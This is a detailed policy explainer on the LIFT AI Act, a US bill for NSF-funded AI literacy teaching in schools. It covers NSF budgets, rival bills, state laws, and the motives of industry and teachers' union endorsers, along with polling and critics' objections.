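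NSF also has a newer program, AI-Ready America, which it funds together with companies and philanthropies. It is meant to take people from AI literacy to "fluency, and eventually, proficiency". It is for individuals, communities and businesses generally, so schools are only one possible audience.

The LIFT AI Act would make AI literacy a named funding purpose and define it. This could help some projects that don't fit neatly into existing programs. For example, a history unit on checking a chatbot's claims against primary sources is an awkward fit for a computer science program, but it would clearly qualify for an AI literacy award.

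### What a specific authorization could still do

Congress often authorizes things that an agency can already do, usually to make them a priority or to help them survive a change of president. The law for Computer Science for All, for example, passed at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, and NSF has made awards under the program during both of Donald Trump's terms and Joe Biden's. The law may not be the main reason the program survived, since teaching children to code has been popular in both parties.

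The 2017 law is also stronger than the LIFT AI Act. It directs NSF to make awards, develop measures of success and report the results to Congress. If NSF stopped making awards, it would have to explain to Congress why it had no results to report, whereas under the LIFT AI Act it could stop without telling anyone.

An authorization can also help members of Congress secure funding for a program. The appropriations committees, which write the spending bills, receive far more requests than they can meet, and a lawmaker can argue that Congress has already endorsed the program. Rounds is well placed to make that argument because he sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee.

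Congress does not always fund what it authorizes for NSF. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized more than $15 billion for the agency in 2024, but Congress provided $9.06 billion. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, criticizes laws that "loaded the agency with obligations and never sent the money". Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, argues that its standing in the executive branch has collapsed over the past 20 years but that the appropriations committees never stopped defending it. If Widder is right, an AI literacy program would depend more on what appropriators write into a spending bill than on the LIFT AI Act.

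### NSF's education budget

Most of NSF's work with schools comes from its STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) Education Directorate. The figures below are for fiscal years, which begin on October 1 of the previous calendar year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, White House request | 2027, House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF total | $8.83 billion | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | $7.00 billion |
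| STEM education | $1.17 billion | $938 million | $428 million | No separate amount |

Some accounts put the 2025 total at $9.06 billion. The difference is $234 million for construction, which Congress labeled emergency funding. President Trump canceled it after deciding the needs were not emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The 2027 request leaves out a separate $900 million for an Antarctic research ship.

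So far, Congress has protected NSF from the deepest proposed cuts. For 2026, both the White House and the House bill would have ended the separate account for STEM education. The final law provided $938 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. That was 20% less than in 2025.

The same dispute is under way for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill 32 to 28 on May 13, 2026, according to *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) from AERA, an education researchers' association. The bill would move STEM education into NSF's main research account. Education would then lose the guaranteed amount that comes with having its own account, and NSF could shift the money to physics or computing. *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill*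 (2026) from COSSA, an association of social science organizations, concludes that the bill would leave the directorate's funding unclear, but describes the bill as unlikely to become law. No Senate figure for 2027 is known.

The administration favors AI but is shrinking the part of NSF that funds STEM education, and AI literacy involves both. The White House request would cut NSF's spending on AI by 32% and on STEM education by 64% from 2025 levels. Under this budget, NSF expects the number of schoolteachers in its programs to fall from about 37,000 to 8,600, and the number of schoolchildren from about 132,000 to 41,000.

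The LIFT AI Act doesn't specify which part of NSF would make the awards. The director could choose the technology directorate, which includes AI-Ready America and would lose a smaller share of its budget. That might protect the money, but that directorate exists mainly to turn research into products and jobs. Its staff may have less experience than the education directorate's in judging whether a lesson suits nine-year-olds.

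### Canceled and delayed awards

Even when Congress appropriates money, NSF may be slow to award it or cancel grants it has already made. Federal agencies canceled thousands of science grants in fiscal year 2025, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). NSF canceled well over a thousand, and its STEM Education Directorate lost the most. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSF and other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers, but the order did not cover researchers elsewhere.

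New awards then slowed. By mid-September 2026, with two weeks of the fiscal year left, NSF had made 6,200 awards, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. It had committed $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion a year earlier. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports these figures and notes that NSF can keep its unspent money for another year. So the money isn't lost, but a school that has agreed to join a trial in the fall can't easily wait for it.

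Smaller staffs may be part of the explanation. The account that pays for NSF's employees and operations fell from $448 million in 2025 to $355 million in 2026. The account also covers rent, and NSF has moved to a smaller headquarters, so its staff may not have shrunk by the same proportion.

NSF's recent calls for proposals offer little to education researchers. On August 17, 2026, NSF published 12 calls for "foundational research" that covered all its directorates except those for STEM education and social science, according to COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026). Eight days later, it dropped STEM education from the subjects eligible for its graduate fellowships. The fellowship change could matter for longer, because today's graduate students would run the trials of AI literacy lessons in the 2030s.

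NSF is likely to consolidate its funding opportunities further. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of NSF's director, wrote that the agency was consolidating and simplifying them. The LIFT AI Act lets NSF make awards through existing programs, but this is less useful if fewer of them concern schools.

A rule proposed by the White House budget office would also let political appointees, not peer reviewers, decide which proposals receive federal money, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the change before the House Science Committee in July, four weeks after the committee approved the LIFT AI Act, and said NSF's awards would still be based on merit. The bill requires merit review but doesn't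 make the reviewers' rankings binding, so an appointee could probably pass over the highest-rated AI literacy project without breaking the law.

At the same hearing, lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants, and Kratsios did not know the details. He also announced $5 billion for AI in science, which will come from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies. This money is for researchers who use AI, not for teaching children about it, and may leave less for education.

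### The December 11 deadline

Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026 without a full-year budget. At the start of September, Congress had agreed on a stopgap that keeps education programs at the previous year's funding levels until December 11, as Lieberman (2026) reports in *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December*. Without a new law by then, parts of the government will shut down for the third time in 2026.

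Another stopgap is the most likely outcome. Rounds told reporters in November that he wasn't hearing anyone talk about finishing the spending bills, only about a stopgap "until sometime in February or March". The White House has suggested March 31, and some Democrats prefer February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

A stopgap would keep funding for NSF's education directorate near its 2026 level for a few more months, far above the White House request. But stopgaps normally bar agencies from starting programs they did not fund the year before. If the LIFT AI Act passed in December, NSF would probably have to wait for a full-year budget to create a new AI literacy program, but it could add AI literacy to an existing program sooner.

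### What $10 million would buy

The bill doesn't specify an amount. If Congress set aside $10 million for AI literacy awards, that would be about 1% of the 2026 budget for STEM education.

NSF estimates that its average research grant in 2025 was $192,400 a year for three years, or about $577,000 in all. At that size, $10 million would fund 17 projects. Under the 2027 request, NSF expects to make fewer but larger grants, averaging $218,800 a year for 3.2 years, so $10 million would fund 14.

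The Computer Science for All projects that RTI International examined served an average of about 150 educators and 3,100 students each. If 17 AI literacy projects served as many people each, they would reach about 2,600 educators and 52,000 students over several years. US public schools have more than three million teachers and nearly 50 million students, so the projects would directly involve about one student in a thousand.

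Individual figures vary a lot around these averages. The grant figures cover all of NSF's fields, and a large trial with a delayed test would cost more than a small project to write a unit. A program of this size makes sense only if other schools adopt what the projects produce. Seventeen projects could create several good courses and a reliable test for any teacher to download.

Competition for the money would be strong. NSF expected to fund 19% of all competitive proposals in 2025, but only 8% under the 2027 budget request. At that rate, about 11 in 12 applicants would spend weeks on a proposal that doesn't get funded.

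### The federal effort outside the bill

Several agencies are already working on AI education under Trump's April 2025 executive order, which supplied much of the wording of the bill's "sense of Congress" section. The order created a White House task force and directed the Department of Education to favor AI in some of its grant competitions and the Department of Labor to promote AI apprenticeships. An executive order can redirect agencies' existing money, but only Congress can provide more.

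The order's most visible product is the Presidential AI Challenge, a national competition in which students and educators use AI to tackle a problem in their community. NSF plays a small part, offering up to $25,000 extra to people who already hold its awards to support teams with mentors, equipment, stipends and travel. With about 100 teams expected, the total would be at most around $2.5 million.

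An NSF-supported team led by a second-grade teacher and sponsored by North Carolina State University became a national champion in the Challenge in June 2026, according to NSF. The Challenge may produce good classroom projects, but a competition mostly attracts teachers and students who are already interested in AI, and a school with nobody to organize a team gets nothing from it. The LIFT AI Act's awards could reach such schools more easily, since a teacher doesn't have to be an AI enthusiast to teach a tested unit.

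Rounds cited the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which came out in March 2026, in support of the bill. On April 3, the administration's budget request proposed cutting NSF's education spending by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with Rounds's reading of the framework.

### Who gets AI training now

AI training for teachers has spread quickly but unevenly. RAND, a research organization, surveyed US school districts in the fall of 2024 and found that 48% had trained teachers to use AI, up from 23% a year earlier. The share was 67% in low-poverty districts and 39% in high-poverty districts. Fewer districts train students. In a 2025 RAND survey, only about a third of district leaders said they gave students any training in AI.

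The gap between rich and poor districts matters more than the overall figure, which has probably risen since the surveys. Wealthier districts can pay for trainers and for substitutes to cover classes while teachers attend training. The surveys also included any kind of training, so a one-hour demonstration of a lesson-planning tool may have counted as much as a course on chatbot errors.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has made the same complaint about students' access to AI tools and lessons. His office's *Gottheimer Unveils Bipartisan Back-to-School Agenda for AI in K-12 Education* (2026) cites a poll in which 45% of New Jersey students said they frequently used AI for schoolwork, and nearly two-thirds admitted to cheating with it.

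The LIFT AI Act could narrow or widen the gap between richer and poorer districts. Free materials help most in districts that can't afford to buy them. But universities looking for a partner will tend to choose a nearby district with stable staff and time to spare, and the bill doesn't require NSF to favor poorer ones. NSF could counter this by asking applicants to include high-poverty schools and to budget for substitute teachers.

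### Rival federal bills

Several other bills in Congress would support AI teaching in schools, and they differ mainly in who would get the money.

| Bill | Who would get money | What it would pay for | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) | Colleges and nonprofits, from NSF | AI literacy materials, teacher training and assessment | House committee approved it 34–1 |
| NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) | Colleges, nonprofits and groups that include companies, from NSF | Research on teaching AI and using it in class, scholarships, teacher fellowships | House committee approved it 33–0 |
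| K-12 AI Literacy and Readiness Act (H.R. 8747) | States and districts, from existing school grants | AI instruction and teacher training | House committee approved it 18–15 |
| AI LABS Act | K-12 schools, from the Department of Education | Dedicated AI labs and help for teachers | Sponsors announced it in September 2026 |

The NSF AI Education Act overlaps most with the LIFT AI Act. The House Science Committee's adopted text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5351* (2026), would let NSF fund research on AI teaching materials, teacher training and the effects of different approaches on students. It would also cover the use of AI in other subjects, including trials of algebra chatbots, which the LIFT AI Act mostly leaves out. Teachers could receive fellowships of up to a year to train with industry partners. If the NSF bill passed, the LIFT AI Act would add little beyond its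 definition of AI literacy and its support for tools that assess students' AI literacy.

The NSF AI Education Act focuses more on possible harm. At the June markup, members added workshops to identify gaps in the evidence on how AI in the classroom affects children, according to House Science Committee Republicans. The workshops are a modest step because they can list the missing studies but not carry them out. Members rejected an amendment that would have written ExpandAI, an NSF program, into law. They also rejected community college centers, which, according to LegiList's *NSF AI Education Act of 2025*, the original bill had required.

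The bill would authorize about $1.06 billion a year, but most of it would probably go to research rather than education. It extends the general authorization in section 5401 of the 2020 law, which covers both AI research and AI teaching at NSF, at the level set for 2025. That is roughly what NSF already planned to spend on AI that year ($965 million), and the bill doesn't reserve a share for schools.

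H.R. 8747, from Florida Republican Randy Fine, would instead use an existing federal school grant. The House Education and Workforce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8747* (2026) would add AI to the list of things that states may teach with that grant. MeriTalk SLG reports that the bill would not create new spending programs. A district could use the money for lessons without waiting for NSF to hold a competition or a university to finish a trial. But it would have to take the money from something else, and would probably choose from AI courses already on the market. Modern Action records a committee vote of 18 to 15, far closer than the vote on the LIFT AI Act.

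The two bills could work well together. NSF would pay for developing and testing a course, and districts could then use their school grants to train teachers to use it. Neither bill mentions the other, so this would depend on district officials finding the NSF materials and choosing them over those sold by companies.

Under Gottheimer and Obernolte's AI LABS Act, the Department of Education would use new or existing grant programs to help schools set up rooms for AI lessons, similar to the computer labs of the 1980s and 1990s. The department would also have to study who received the resources and how schools used them, which the LIFT AI Act does not require. A dedicated room is an odd priority for a technology that runs on a phone or a cheap laptop, and the teacher training is probably the more useful part.

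Other proposals are less advanced. The LEARN AI Act, H.R. 9907, dates from July 23, 2026, so it missed the June markup (U.S. Congress' *LEARN AI Act*, 2026). S. 4958, a Senate bill from the same month, would help schools teach AI's dangers, limits and responsible use (PolicySoup's *S. 4958 (119th)*). Ohio Republican Jon Husted's RAISE Act would encourage states to set academic standards for AI (Congress.wiki's *RAISE Act of 2025*). Standards could reach far more students than grants because they influence textbooks and tests in every public school in a state.

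### State laws

States can require AI literacy without Congress, and some have begun to act. A 2024 California law, AB 2876, requires the state's curriculum commission to consider AI literacy when it next revises its frameworks for math, science and history. Those frameworks guide textbook publishers as well as teachers, so the effect could be large. But the revisions come years apart, and the commission, which only has to consider AI literacy, could add very little.

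Ohio's 2025 budget law required every school district to adopt a policy on the use of AI by July 2026. A district can comply by setting rules, such as when students may use a chatbot for homework, without offering AI literacy lessons that teach them how to judge its answers.

Both kinds of law create demand for what the LIFT AI Act would fund. A California publisher will need examples of lessons that work, and an Ohio district with a new policy will need to explain it to teachers. NSF could meet some of that demand under its current powers if it had the money and chose to spend it on schools.

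## Why do AI companies and a teachers' union back the bill, and what do critics say?

The companies that endorse the LIFT AI Act say it will prepare students for work. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), one of the two large US teachers' unions, says it will help students become critical thinkers who use AI on their own terms. Most of these endorsers could also benefit from the bill, which worries critics. Some critics also think schools should have less AI.

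### The endorsers and their reasons

Seven organizations endorsed the Senate bill: AFT, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, the computer maker HP, and two trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). House Science Committee Republicans list three endorsers for the House bill: Google, ITI and SeedAI, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. The Republicans give no reasons for these endorsements. Google and Microsoft belong to ITI, so the endorsers represent fewer separate interests than their number suggests.

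Most of the supporters' stated reasons come from the announcement by Sen. Adam Schiff's office. Microsoft's Fred Humphries wants students to gain skills "essential to the economy of the future", and SIIA's Paul Lekas expects the bill to lay the groundwork for "the workforce of tomorrow". Jason Oxman of ITI praised the bill's support for curricula, evaluation tools and courses for educators. Google's Anne Wall said the next generation must be able to use AI "responsibly and effectively". The announcement quotes nobody from OpenAI or HP.

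AFT president Randi Weingarten instead emphasized that she wants students to be "critical thinkers" rather than "passive consumers". She hopes the bill will help every child regardless of ZIP code. She also credited it with "commonsense guardrails", but that overstates what it does. The bill mentions responsible use of AI but sets no rules for AI products or for how schools use them.

### What the companies could gain

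All four companies already have products in schools. *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools*, a report from the progressive think tank The Century Foundation, cites a New York Times survey in which about 80% of teachers worked in districts that use Google's Chromebook laptops. The laptops now come with Google's Gemini AI tools installed. HP sells Chromebooks and other laptops to schools.

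According to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026), Microsoft is piloting a "learning zone" program on Windows 11 devices that shows teachers in real time what students are doing. It also offers students "copilot notebooks", an AI workspace built around their own materials. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025 and made it free for US schoolteachers until June 2027.

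The LIFT AI Act could lead to sales of these products indirectly, though it would not fund them for schools in general. A district that adopts an AI course may need chatbot accounts for its students, and a teacher who has learned to use AI may ask for a paid version. These sales would be hard to predict.

AI companies could gain more from students getting used to their products early. Apple gave thousands of computers to California schools in the 1980s, partly in the hope that children would grow up preferring Apple. A student who learns to research with Gemini may likewise keep using it as an adult. However, good AI literacy lessons could work against the companies' interests by making students less eager to use AI. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it.

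The companies also want workers who can use AI, because they hire such workers and because employers buy more AI when their staff can use it. They gave this as their reason for supporting the bill. Microsoft has pledged over $4 billion in cash and services for AI training, according to Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?* (2025).

Finally, supporting education may improve the companies' reputation, and endorsing a small grant program requires less of them than changing a product or accepting new rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on education. More than 60 technology companies have signed a White House pledge to supply schools with AI tools and resources.

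The products, the training money and the interest in skilled workers are documented. The claim that the companies back this bill to win young customers or improve their image is an inference. It is reasonable, but they would probably also endorse the bill if they sincerely believed that students need to understand AI.

### The teachers' union and its AI academy

AFT announced the National Academy for AI Instruction on July 8, 2025, nine months before it endorsed the LIFT AI Act. The academy's founding partner was the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), AFT's largest affiliate, which represents New York City teachers. The academy aims to train 400,000 educators in five years, or about one in ten US teachers, according to OpenAI.

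Three AI companies are providing the academy with $23 million. According to Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025), Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000. That is less than $60 for each teacher the academy hopes to train, so most will get only a short course unless the academy finds more money. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is not on either list of the bill's endorsers.

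The AFT said in its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) that it was working with the companies out of "strategic necessity, not blind trust". It argued that AI was already shaping education and that the federal government didn't want to hear from teachers. Weingarten compared the academy to the centers where unions train carpenters and electricians to standards developed with employers. The comparison is imperfect because a contractor who helps train electricians wants good electricians, while an AI company may also want the trainees to choose its product.

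Two of the union's own members, both UFT workplace representatives, complained in MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025) that the academy had launched with little input from ordinary members. The timing partly supports their complaint, because AFT's executive council adopted its resolution endorsing the academy, *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, two weeks after the public announcement.

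A harsher resolution on the website of CFT, AFT's California affiliate, calls the union's acceptance of technology companies' money "a massive conflict of interest", though it is unclear whether CFT adopted the resolution. Truthdig's opinion piece *Randi Weingarten's AI Betrayal* dismisses the academy as "a corporate public relations stunt".

The union may also have had broader reasons to want good relations with Microsoft. An activist's blog post, *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), points to Microsoft's earlier partnership with the AFL-CIO, the labor federation AFT belongs to. Under it, Microsoft promised to stay neutral when AFL-CIO unions try to organize workers. The promise is valuable to unions, but there is no evidence that it influenced AFT's view of the LIFT AI Act.

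### AFT's turn toward limits

On May 27, 2026, a month after AFT endorsed the bill, Weingarten called for much less technology in classrooms. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the union wanted to ban almost all screen use below third grade and all student-facing AI, such as digital tutors, in elementary school. Older students would use AI only under a teacher's supervision. Weingarten said she was "not calling for a ban on AI or a bonfire of Chromebooks."

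Delegates backed the plan at AFT's convention in July, according to *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026). The resolution they adopted, AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also commits the union to promoting the academy. These positions are in tension, because AFT wants a new research consortium on AI and students to be free of industry funding, while its own academy, which lists research among its purposes, depends on funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

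Weingarten said in May that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the academy's curriculum. As head of the union, she has an interest in defending the arrangement, so an outside review of the training materials would be better evidence. She also said the companies had been slow to accept the academy's safety and privacy standards because they would have to change their products.

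Microsoft signed a binding agreement to meet those standards in September. Among other things, Microsoft may not offer students chatbots that simulate human relationships or use student data to train AI models, except for some safety data. The agreement took effect for existing school contracts on November 1. AFT (2026) announced a similar agreement with Anthropic on November 9. OpenAI was still negotiating in September, and it is unclear whether it has signed since.

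National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) allows school districts outside the academy to ask for the same protections. This is an achievement for the union, and suggests that taking the companies' money has not stopped it from making demands on them. But the protections have gaps. Microsoft may still "improve products" with data about how students use its tools once it has removed identifying details, and Sparks notes that AI can often identify the people such data describes. The main terms also cover only privacy and safety, not whether a course favors one company's chatbot.

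AFT's support for the LIFT AI Act still makes sense after this change in position. In its May plan, AFT asked the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI companies, and the bill would let NSF fund some of that training. The academy might apply for an award if it is legally a nonprofit. But the bill would also let NSF fund a project that gives second graders a chatbot, which AFT now opposes.

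### Could companies shape what NSF pays for?

Critics of programs like this worry about industry capture, in which companies gain control of a public program meant to serve others. The LIFT AI Act has some protection against this. Companies cannot receive awards, applicants must compete, and the money is for research and development rather than software licenses. The bill's definition of AI literacy doesn't favor any product. There is no sign that a company drafted the bill, and much of its opening comes from President Trump's 2025 executive order.

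The danger is that the bill could fund courses that depend on one company's product. For example, a chatbot company could give a nonprofit $1 million, and the nonprofit could apply to NSF to develop a course in which every exercise uses that company's chatbot. The nonprofit would be eligible, and the bill would not require it to mention the gift in its lessons or make them work with other chatbots. A school that adopted the course would then need accounts with that company.

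Banning nonprofits that accept money from AI companies would solve this problem but exclude some experienced applicants. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews children's media and technology, launched a digital literacy curriculum in August 2026. Its Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it tests, although it says it keeps full editorial independence (Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026)).

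NSF's existing conflict-of-interest rules would help in some cases. An institution with more than 50 employees must have a written policy and enforce it. Lead researchers must tell their institution about significant financial interests that the project could affect, including those of their spouses and dependent children. The usual threshold is $10,000 in payments or shares. The institution must manage, reduce or eliminate any conflict before it spends NSF's money. A professor who earns $30,000 a year advising Google would have to disclose that income before designing a course around Gemini.

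These rules cover the finances of individual researchers, not those of their employers. A salary from the organization applying for the award does not count as a conflict, so staff at the nonprofit in the example would have nothing to disclose even if the chatbot company paid for most of its work. Much the same would be true at a university that had received a large gift from Microsoft. Nonprofits with 50 or fewer employees don't need a policy.

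Under separate NSF rules, outside experts who review proposals must declare their ties to applicants, and NSF keeps those with serious conflicts away from the proposals concerned. Applicants also have to list other support for their senior researchers, which can reveal company money or free software. These disclosures can help NSF notice a problem, but NSF doesn't have to reject a course because it relies on one product.

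NSF could close most of the gap by adding a few sentences to its call for proposals. These would require applicants to disclose gifts from AI companies, publish their materials for free, and show that the lessons work with at least two companies' products or without any. Congress could also write these conditions into the bill.

Company influence is also a risk if the bill fails. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic already pay for AFT's training, and Microsoft gave the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, $325,000 to develop short online courses. With public money, a university could write a course that criticizes those companies without worrying about its funding. That is a good reason for someone who distrusts the AI industry to support the bill, but only if Congress provides the money.

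### Do students and teachers "already hate" AI literacy?

404 Media, a technology news site, wrote that the bill would "shoehorn in" AI literacy, and that students and their teachers "already hate" it. "Shoehorn in" is an exaggeration, since no school would have to teach anything NSF paid for. Polls from the past year give little support to the claim that students and teachers hate it.

Few teenagers have had the AI lessons they are said to hate. In Common Sense Media's national survey, published in August 2026, only 27% said a teacher had ever talked with them about what AI is and how it works, though the announcement doesn't give the sample size. Students are also divided about using AI. In an earlier survey of 1,100 people aged 12 to 17, 52% thought using AI for school assignments was innovative and should be encouraged, while 34% thought it was unethical (Klein, 2026, *Teens Say They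 Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments*).

Teachers are less enthusiastic. In an Education Week survey of 651 teachers from February and March 2026, 13% were "not at all" eager to learn about integrating AI into their teaching and 24% were only "slightly" eager. The survey is included in aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas* (2026), a catalog of 360 studies. Having more than a third of teachers with little or no interest is a serious problem for a bill that relies on willing teachers. But the question was about using AI to teach, and a teacher who dislikes AI-written lesson plans may still want students to know why chatbots make mistakes.

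A survey of 1,019 educators for IBM, which sells AI, was more relevant to AI literacy. Vilcarino (2026) reports that most felt confident they could work teaching about AI into their lessons, though feeling able to do this doesn't mean they wanted to.

Parents and voters have answered more questions, and their answers depend heavily on whether the question is about using AI in school or teaching students about it:

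| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Using AI in school** | | | |
| Institute for Family Studies, July 2026 | 2,000 parents | Support or oppose a policy "to pause the introduction of AI into schools" | 75% support, 25% oppose |
| The Century Foundation, May 2026 | 2,002 registered voters | Which of three approaches schools should take to technology and AI | 49% minimal use with government limits; 28% proven tools with rules; 23% no new rules |
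| **Teaching about AI** | | | |
| National Parents Union, May–June 2026 | 1,527 public school parents | How important it is that their child's school focuses on "teaching students how to use AI effectively" | 63% important; 21% not too important; 12% should not focus on it at all |
| Child Trends, December 2025 | 720 parents and caregivers of 12- to 18-year-olds | How schools should teach responsible AI use | 58% across all classes; 29% in specific classes only; 14% not at all |

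The results of the first poll, from Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026), add up to 100%, so parents may not have had the option of saying they were unsure. A pause is also easy to support because it sounds cautious and temporary. Beecher Local's *Survey* (2026) found that 60% of parents supported the use of AI in classrooms, based on monthly surveys of about 1,300 school parents from March to May. If both figures were right for the same group of parents, at least 35% would have to support both classroom AI and a pause on introducing it. That is possible, but it suggests that many parents do not have settled views.

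The questions about teaching produced much less opposition. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) has the smallest sample in the table, but it used a panel of randomly chosen households, so its result is more trustworthy than the sample size suggests. The same parents were almost evenly split over whether AI would help (34%) or harm (36%) the quality of their child's education, so some of them must expect harm and still want schools to teach about AI.

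Similarly, 85% of voters in The Century Foundation's poll were concerned about students using AI to finish assignments without learning the material. K-12 Dive reports that 80% were also concerned that schools do too little to prepare students for a world that AI is changing. The LIFT AI Act addresses the second concern more directly than the first.

Support for teaching about AI is broad, but few parents consider it a top priority. In National Parents Union (2026), 17% of parents thought that teaching students to use AI effectively was one of the most important things for their child's school to focus on, compared with 73% for supporting students' academic needs. None of these polls asked about the LIFT AI Act or federal grants for AI literacy, so they don't show whether the public supports the bill.

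### Lost learning, screen time and crowded timetables

Students who let AI do their work may not learn to do it themselves. The Century Foundation cites a working paper in which students who had used AI on math problems did significantly worse when they had to work without it. It also cites a 2025 MIT study that warned of "cognitive debt" in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, but that study had only 54 participants, all adults, so it is weak evidence about children. In Common Sense Media's survey, 39% of teenagers who used AI for assignments felt they were missing out on learning.

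Most of this evidence is about using AI for schoolwork, which the bill wouldn't mainly fund. A course could use the math finding to show students why they should try an exercise alone first. But some AI literacy courses would give students more practice with chatbots, and one that taught only efficient prompting could make the problem worse. The bill doesn't distinguish between these kinds of courses, so NSF and its reviewers would have to.

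Blocking AI at school does not keep students away from it. Of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had run into a blocked tool on a school network or device, and 59% of those, or about a quarter of the whole group, had switched to a personal device. They would benefit from knowing how to use AI well, whatever their school's policy.

Screen time is a separate objection. In the National Parents Union poll, 75% of parents wanted a daily limit on screen time for learning at school, although 74% thought their child's school used computers and tablets about the right amount. The AFT wants no screens before third grade, with exceptions for needs such as disabilities.

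AI literacy can be taught without screens. Young children can sort pictures of cats and dogs by hand, then see how a rule based on a few examples fails on an unusual dog. Older students can mark the errors in a printed chatbot answer. The LIFT AI Act allows hands-on learning tools and doesn't require them to be digital. But teenagers probably need some screen time, because the bill's definition of AI literacy includes using AI effectively, and students don't practice that by only reading printed answers.

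Teachers also have little time to spare, and time spent on chatbots leaves less for other teaching when many students are behind in the basics. The Century Foundation notes that only 35% of twelfth graders were proficient in reading and 22% in math on the latest national test. In its resolution, the AFT says public money should go to priorities such as smaller classes and libraries before "unproven or harmful AI technologies".

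Adding AI literacy to existing subjects would reduce the class time it takes. The bill permits this, and most parents in the Child Trends survey preferred it. A history class that already compares sources could add a chatbot's account, which would take perhaps 20 extra minutes. A technical explanation of how a chatbot learns from data is harder to fit in and would probably replace something in science or math. The objection is strongest where students can't yet read well enough to check what a chatbot tells them.

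### Should schools limit AI first?

The two largest US school districts restricted AI in September 2026. New York City banned student-facing AI through eighth grade for the school year and allowed a few approved tools in high schools. Hours later, Los Angeles announced it would bar all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for one year (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

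Supporters of these policies think schools adopted AI before anyone knew whether it was safe. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in New York, wants stricter limits for high schoolers too, because even adults use chatbots as free therapy and teenagers are especially vulnerable. Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher who belongs to the same UFT caucus, welcomed the new policy. Their coalition still objects to pilot programs in some schools, the lack of ways to evaluate tools, and how few restrictions apply to staff. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, praised AFT's agreement with Microsoft but asked whether schools should use AI products at all, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026).

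Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, supports New York's ban even though his union helped found the AI academy. He wants trained teachers to examine AI materials before the city considers lifting the ban. This is a more practical version of "limit AI first" because it includes a plan for the pause. The LIFT AI Act could help pay to train those teachers.

New York has also shown that a district can restrict AI while teaching about it. ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026) reports that, along with the ban, the district is setting up AI literacy classes twice a year for all public high school students. A teacher there could still explain how a chatbot works to a seventh grader, who can't use one in class.

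The bill would not override either district's policy. A Los Angeles project that needed students to use chatbots on school devices would have to wait or go elsewhere, but one that used printed examples could probably go ahead. Federal grants also move slowly, which weakens the case for delaying the bill until schools have settled their rules. Even if the bill passed this month, NSF would still have to get funding, collect proposals and review them, so the first tested courses would probably arrive well after both one-year policies had ended.

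People who want to keep AI out of schools permanently disagree with the bill on a more basic level, and may see lessons on using AI "effectively" as making it seem inevitable. A course that includes reasons not to use AI would only partly meet this objection, because the bill's definition of AI literacy requires some skill in using it.
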